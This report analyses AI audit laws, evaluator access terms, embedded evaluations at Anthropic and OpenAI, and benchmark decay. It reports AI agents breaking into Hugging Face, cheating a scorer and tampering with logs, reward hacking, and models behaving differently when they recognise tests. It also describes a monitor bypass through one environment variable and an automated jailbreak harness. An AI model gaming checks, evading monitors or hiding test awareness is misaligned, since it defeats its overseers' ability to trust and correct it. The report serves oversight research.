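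Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Virginia has ordered officials to study a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026), so other states may follow.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. The original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version omits this. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

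Developers still have to publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As in Illinois, a promise in the plan could become binding if it is specific, but a vague one would require little. The law doesn't guarantee those third parties any particular access or require them to use current methods.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office might be able to ask for more detail about outside testing. If it tried to mandate audits, developers could argue that legislators had already considered and rejected them.

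### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among the sponsors of H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

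The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its sponsors' text, contains two kinds of review. The first is an annual compliance audit for "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the auditor's access also includes "personnel" and "systems", which would make it easier for the auditor to insist on interviews and possibly on using the model.

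Illinois and the federal bill would cover different companies. Suppose two developers have each trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. One earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years, so it needs an audit in Illinois but wouldn't under the bill. The other earned $60 million and spent $2 billion, so it would need an audit only under the bill.

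The second review is for "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months. Besides the compliance audit, they would need continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas a compliance auditor would only check whether the developer follows its framework.

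Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If an IVO expects $5 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. But if weak tests missed a dangerous ability and the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model should fail. The bill doesn't expressly require an IVO to run its own tests, but an IVO would struggle to estimate such a probability without good tests.

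An applicant for a licence must submit its benchmarks and methods, with a plan for making them "keep pace with technological and organizational changes". A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would decide whether the plan is adequate and set minimum requirements for assessments. The official would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods "obsolete" for checking that developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough.

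"Obsolete" is a lower standard than the EU Code's "at least state-of-the-art", because a scaffold a year behind the best available one can still find some dangerous abilities. Revocation is a drastic penalty when there are few qualified evaluators, so the Under Secretary may hesitate to use it. Revising the minimum requirements often would probably do more to keep methods current, but the bill sets no schedule for revisions.

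The IVO would get timely access to unredacted "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information it reasonably needs. The developer's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its access. The report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't remove criticism before the official saw it. A developer that withheld access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the access clause doesn't mention fine-tuning, helpful-only models or computing power, so the parties would still have to agree on what "systems" includes.

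If passed, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois and New York laws among those targeted. The example company with $600 million in revenue would then probably need no audit.

### Should the law leave methods to auditors?

Leaving methods to professional judgement lets auditors tailor their work to the company and adopt new techniques without waiting for the law to be amended. It can also protect trade secrets, because an auditor who reads documents in a secure room learns less about how a model works than one who studies its activations. Developers also get some legal certainty, since they know what they have promised in their own frameworks and courts can ask practising auditors what their profession accepts.

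Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. At a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Citizen Portal also reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. Financial auditors, by contrast, have detailed written rules. Bennett was arguing against the registry, but a lack of standards is also a problem for the Illinois law. If AI auditors have few generally accepted standards, they can defend almost any method as professional judgement.

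Cost makes this worse. Suppose one firm offers to review a developer's documents for $300,000, and another offers to review them and rerun the developer's most important tests for $1.5 million. Both could satisfy the Illinois law, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Hands-on work is expensive. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, required about $400,000 in model usage, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided that usage for free, but the Illinois law doesn't expressly require developers to do the same for their auditors.

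Evaluators can do much of the deeper testing through an interface without receiving the weights, so the argument about trade secrets is weaker than it looks. Legal certainty is a better reason for caution, particularly where a company faces penalties. But a law can require auditors to report whether the developer's tests were up to date while letting them choose how to gather evidence.

An auditor could also rerun a sample of the tests. If 5 of a developer's 40 tests were badly flawed and the auditor reran 8 at random with better methods, the auditor would have about a 69% chance of including at least one flawed test. The auditor would need access to the model and enough computing power, which the Illinois law doesn't clearly guarantee.

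### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | Required methods | Auditor's access | Who updates the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026, audits from 2028) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | "All materials reasonably necessary" | State legislators, with recommendations from the emergency management agency |
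| California SB 813 (signed September 2026, criteria due by 2028) | Nobody | Applicants propose their own, and the agency sets approval criteria | Depends on the contract | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 (signed September 2026, registration required from 2029) | Nobody | Rules on independence and reporting, but no required tests | Depends on the contract | Government Operations Agency, within the limits of the law |
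| New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Nobody | None for outside evaluators | Depends on the contract | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within the limits of the law |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (introduced July 2026) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | "Generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Congress, while the Under Secretary updates the minimum content of frameworks |
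| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment (introduced July 2026) | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Methods that "keep pace" with frontier development, with loss of licence if they become obsolete | Unredacted materials and records, personnel and systems | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

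## Voluntary standards and embedded evaluators

Where no law guarantees evaluators access to a model, they need a contract that does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without an agreement risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Evaluators and developers have each published their views on what a good agreement contains. In 2026, two developers also let evaluators work inside their companies, where evaluators can see much more but depend more on the people they are evaluating.

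### A minimum written by evaluators

Transluce's launch event invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest. The forum's standard, AEF-1 (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025), sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Its condition on access, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is that the evaluator needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

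Under this wording, the access an evaluator needs depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. An evaluator testing whether customers can get a chatbot to explain a cyberattack needs the version customers will use, with its filters on. Testing whether the model is hiding an ability probably requires fine-tuning it. If the developer allows only queries for the second test, an evaluator who follows AEF-1 can ask for more access, decline the work, or change the question.

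Changing the question is the easiest of these. Queries can show whether a model displays an ability when asked, so an evaluation with that narrower aim could meet the access condition and still miss a hidden ability. Readers therefore need to check what the evaluator set out to measure before they are reassured by the result.

Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so developers and evaluators can still disagree about what access is sufficient.

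SecureBio, an evaluator that follows AEF-1, publishes its own rules on redaction. It withholds dangerous biological information and protected intellectual property, but does not let developers redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions entirely private.

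Evaluators wrote AEF-1, including the rules for their own independence. Several of them work at organisations, such as METR and Transluce, that would benefit from better access. Bak-Coleman complains that the standard misses past consulting work and pending job offers, the kind of gap one would expect when a profession regulates itself.

### What developers ask of evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among AI developers and leaves more decisions to them. Developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessments should go, based on what is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". For evaluators who use their own methods, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

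That is a weak endorsement, since many capability tests depend on a helpful-only model. The Forum also accepts open-ended assessments by a developer's own staff, if those staff are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. They may have excellent access, but they still work for the company that wants to release the model.

The Forum's advice on methods is more useful. Assessors can rerun tests with results close to a danger threshold, where a small error could change the decision. They can also check whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real hacking ability or just skill at puzzles. The Forum acknowledges that document review is limited because documents describe how a system is meant to work, not how it actually works.

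In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to decide what claim they want to support before they choose a harness.

| Claim | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would have |
| One model performs better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses |
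| The safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by such an attacker, including any software the attacker would build |

The token budget can matter as much as the harness. In tests by UK AISI on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising, and considering the cost per success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $40, one success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

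Scores can also be too high. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

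OpenAI cites UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 as an example for safeguards. The institute's red-teamers found one attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically over many turns. Testing only with hand-typed prompts would have understated what a skilled attacker could do.

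OpenAI also gives some evaluators the model's written reasoning, which METR and Apollo Research have used since GPT-5. This access changed how Apollo could interpret a sandbagging test of GPT-5.5. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or erase some of its knowledge, and it still answered correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these runs and in none of the comparison runs. Correct answers are less reassuring when the model suspects it is being tested.

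These recommendations demand more of evaluators than of developers. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the harness, the budget, the safeguards and their checks for errors, but sets no minimum for the time or model access they receive. The playbook doesn't mention fine-tuning or activations, or who decides what an evaluator may publish. An evaluator given only the public version of a model for four days could follow every reporting recommendation by describing those conditions accurately.

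OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex and gives them advice on elicitation. This should prevent some false negatives from poor scaffolds. But an evaluator who relies entirely on OpenAI's software and advice is likely to miss whatever OpenAI missed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as groundwork for common standards. The playbook would be a good start as a standard for reporting, but a regulator would have to add the rules on access.

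### How much an audit can prove

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
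| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | More about risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken on trust | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to detect a dishonest company | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

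These levels are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe how much access a developer gives an evaluator. An evaluator could have full white-box access (AL3) and use it for three days to test one model's hacking skills. The audit would still provide little assurance about the company, because it would not cover how staff use the model internally or who can override a safety decision.

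The swapped-answer experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho helps explain why AAL-4 is so far off. Even with access to a small classifier's internals, their probe was far from reliable at detecting when a developer had returned the answer to a different question. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out this sort of trick for a model with billions of parameters, and for the company's records and staff interviews.

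Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, for example after a change to the software around the model. An auditor who stays at the company could notice such a change, unlike one who visits once a year.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators have employee-like access and usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that some risks can't be assessed well in any other way. They focus on how developers use their own models, for instance to write code, run experiments and train other models. Tests commissioned only before a public release may never cover a model that stays inside the company.

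In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors AI agents at Anthropic. The system checked only traffic that other software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The evaluator could change the label and route an agent's activity around the monitor by changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on.

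METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. White-box access to Claude would not have revealed it, because it was in the company's software, not the model. Anthropic could have copied the monitoring system for a remote evaluator, but the evaluator would have had trouble checking that the copy matched the original, particularly since such systems change constantly.

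Outsiders also usually see only the final result of training. During one phase of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that undesirable behaviour can increase during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its plans innocently or stops writing them down. Someone who tests only the released model could miss it. An embedded evaluator could test copies of the model saved during training and check what the company was rewarding when the behaviour increased.

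The developer's own checks don't always catch such problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, but the model showed a strong tendency to join the attack on Hugging Face when researchers simulated it.

Working on site also avoids the risk of stolen access keys, but it creates other risks for the company because evaluators overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their work.

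Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed the idea and outlined some minimum conditions.

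A promise of "employee-like access" leaves a lot to negotiate, since a new recruit and a senior researcher have very different permissions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as senior alignment researchers or staff who do similar risk assessments. Developers would also have to provide any further information evaluators request or share a specific reason for refusing.

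The Frontier Model Forum's principle of giving out only the minimum information necessary, by contrast, requires evaluators to show that they need something before they get it. They can usually do this when they are rerunning a known test, but it is much harder when they are looking for problems nobody has thought of. For example, the METR employee could hardly have justified a request for the code that labels agent traffic by citing a flaw that was still unknown.

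### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

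According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions agreed in advance, did not let them query the main model involved, and required them to let it redact any non-public information from their report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

The investigators also had more material than they could read. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings notes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during the incident. Even at ten minutes per agent, reading what they had all done would take 200 hours, and three people working eight hours a day have 144 hours in six days. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

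The investigators still learned a lot. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators found that one of the agents' main motivations was to understand how the scoring program worked.

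Records of what the agents did and wrote are good evidence for most of these findings. An agent's message about fooling the scorer shows that the agent discussed it, and one clear example is enough to prove that the behaviour occurred. The finding about motives is less certain because it relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always accurate.

Without access to the model, the investigators couldn't test their explanations. If the agents cheated to understand the scorer, giving them a full description of it should reduce the cheating. An investigator with the model and enough computing power could run the task with and without the description and compare the results. The investigators also couldn't find out whether the agents would have gone further if the test had lasted another week.

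They also could not establish what in the model's training had caused the behaviour or whether OpenAI's fixes would stop it from recurring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to answer such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

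OpenAI also influenced what counted as the incident. Greenblatt writes that the company defined it as the period from 7 to 13 July, while the web version of the report on Redwood Research's site (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, so the findings don't show whether the same thing happened then. Within these limits, the investigators pushed for better evidence by asking how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and requesting a more complete set of transcripts.

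The right to redact seems to have done less damage than it could have. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers who trust the investigators can therefore trust that the published findings are not missing a crucial qualification. But the investigators couldn't vouch for records that OpenAI never gave them.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigators still published findings under them that were plainly embarrassing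 for OpenAI, so their report was more than a formality.

### Deeper access and independence

Goyal, Cen and Ho describe a spectrum of auditing arrangements. One end has a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access, and the other has many outside auditors with less access and more independence.

Working inside a company makes evaluators more independent in one respect, since they rely less on what the company tells them. For example, an embedded evaluator with the same access as OpenAI's risk team could have read the internal results that METR knew only from OpenAI's statement.

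However, their judgement is easier to influence. They spend time with the people whose work they criticise, and the company can decide not to renew the arrangement. They may also depend on the company for computing power, as the Hugging Face investigators did, or hope for a job there. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and Brundage and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

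The table compares the two assessments so far with the terms that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Recommended terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One | Three | A team with all the expertise it needs, from several organisations if necessary |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days | Continuous |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Seven questions about one incident | Monitoring, security controls on agents, and model alignment |
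| Redaction | Some sensitive details | Any non-public information | Only narrowly defined sensitive information |
| Public reports | One | One | Detailed reports at least every quarter |

Editorial control is probably the most important of these terms. Under the recommended arrangement, the developer sees each report before publication and can redact sensitive details, but the evaluator ensures that the developer doesn't remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The evaluator also tells readers if a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious problems go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if nobody at the company deals with them.

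Some of the protections offered to developers would undo this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention exit clauses that let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. Suppose ten companies have such a clause and evaluators find serious problems at four of them. If those four withdraw, the public sees only the six reassuring reports. A developer worried about errors could instead check the facts and publish a reply, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest.

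Supervising embedded evaluators creates a similar conflict. Employees may tell an evaluator in the corridor about concerns they haven't raised with their managers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list this as a risk for developers, because such conversations can also reveal trade secrets. For the public, these conversations are one of the best reasons to have evaluators on site. Employees are unlikely to tell an evaluator anything they wouldn't tell their manager if a company escort is listening, so escorts make more sense in rooms with sensitive equipment than in interviews.

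Embedded work also takes people away from other tests. An evaluation firm with 20 specialists that places four at each of three developers has eight left to test new models before release. The two kinds of work don't replace each other. The METR employee at Anthropic tested a monitoring system, not whether Claude can help someone make a weapon. A remote team with a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it can test for that.

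As long as hosting embedded evaluators is voluntary, companies that do it take a risk that others avoid. One developer may have to explain a published flaw in its monitoring while a competitor's identical flaw goes unreported. Charnock, Williams and colleagues fear that this could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to offer less access. Requiring every large developer to host embedded evaluators would remove the disadvantage, but neither the EU's Code nor the American state laws signed so far do this.

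## Why evaluation methods go out of date, and how rules can keep up

Even an embedded evaluator with complete access will get a misleading result from an outdated test. Tests go out of date when models reach the top score, learn the answers during training or detect that they are being tested. Other tests were faulty from the start, but nobody noticed until models became good enough to expose the errors. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve mathematics, coding and puzzles, but many tests of dangerous capabilities are built in much the same way.

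### Models outgrow the test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The hardest problems would take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model in July 2025 solved 6.3% of the Tier 4 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

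| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Edition of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

The Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

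Part of the rise came from correcting the test. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected edition, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. If no answer to those 19 could have earned a point, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 set would have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been closer to the maximum than it appeared.

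Saturation can also hide how much more dangerous a new model is. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for Astra, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen these older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

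Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old test and seven times as high on the new one. The new tasks may be harder, so Astra's fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much the models had memorised. But an evaluator who had only the old test would have badly underestimated the difference between them.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from real software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers independently checked each task. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using it.

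OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the automatic check required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. If none of the 82 tasks were solvable, the highest score a model could legitimately reach on the whole set would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, and flaws in the test may largely explain why their progress had slowed.

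Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden check required a setting the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

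OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these are easy to pass because their checks accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

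A rule that had adopted OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and named SWE-bench Pro would soon have required providers to use a broken test.

Audits by developers are more likely to miss errors that raise a model's scores than errors that lower them. A developer has a commercial reason to look for errors that lower its scores, and the first audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed. In the second audit, AI agents found overly lenient checks in 4.1% of all tasks, while human engineers found them in 9.4%.

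### The harness changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider's models, Astra could carry forward only its own written notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories (compaction).

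The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 in model usage compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a generic harness that removes it puts them at a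 disadvantage. A harness that suits one generation of models can therefore be outdated for the next.

ARC Prize will report both scores from now on because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing providers, but the higher score matters more for a dangerous-capability test, since a capable attacker would use the best harness available. If the danger threshold had been 80%, an evaluator using the Standard harness would have cleared Astra.

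Mixing scores from the two harnesses leads to false comparisons. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%.

### Too few long tasks

METR bases its time horizons on a suite of 228 tasks, only 5 of which take a person 16 hours or more. One more success or failure on those 5 changes the success rate for the longest tasks by 20 percentage points.

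The shortage made scoring choices decisive when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
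|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a provider had set its danger threshold at 50 hours, the model would have passed under METR's usual method and failed under the other two.

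Each method has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR needed more long tasks and tasks that were harder to cheat on. Better access would not have solved this problem, because METR already had the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw written reasoning.

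### Models that recognise a test

A more capable model may recognise a test that seems realistic to a less capable one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment on how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

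This is good evidence that awareness of being tested can change behaviour, although it comes from a single model. An ordinary test of o3 would have suggested a rate about half as high as the model showed without that awareness.

To tell whether a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators mainly read its reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with only 0.8% for suspicion the model mentioned in writing.

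In its tests, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's when testers explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps to solve a problem. Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

Better elicitation can make this worse. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries information forward only in notes that people can read. The Provider Adapter harness, which produces much higher scores, also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

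Less visible reasoning makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. It warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for Sol. That may well be a real improvement, but the score alone can't rule out that Astra learned to avoid detection.

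### Does the state of the art now require white-box access?

Apollo Research argues that black-box tests are no longer good enough to assess loss of control. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release and never mention its suspicion. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to assume that awareness affects every black-box result. It makes three recommendations:

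- Evaluators should at least get raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations.
- If a provider can suppress a model's awareness of tests by steering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the provider's own, unless the provider shows that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

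Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for the leading developers and would receive the access it recommends. It wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

The o3 experiment supports only part of the argument. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary queries don't allow, but they didn't need activations or gradients. The experiment is therefore a good reason to let evaluators read and edit the raw reasoning.

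The case for sharing activations by default is weaker. A probe that finds signs of awareness doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently without that awareness, and probes trained on one kind of lie often miss others. Apollo Research claims that signals are harder to suppress through training in activations than in written answers, but it gives no figures.

Steering is more useful because it tests behaviour directly. When Anthropic suppressed awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. An evaluator who repeats this has to check that steering changes only the model's awareness, since a clumsy adjustment could itself cause bad behaviour.

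The assumption about black-box results is also too strong, because a model's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens reassuring results, particularly those about what the model chooses to do. It doesn't cast doubt on a skill that the model has displayed.

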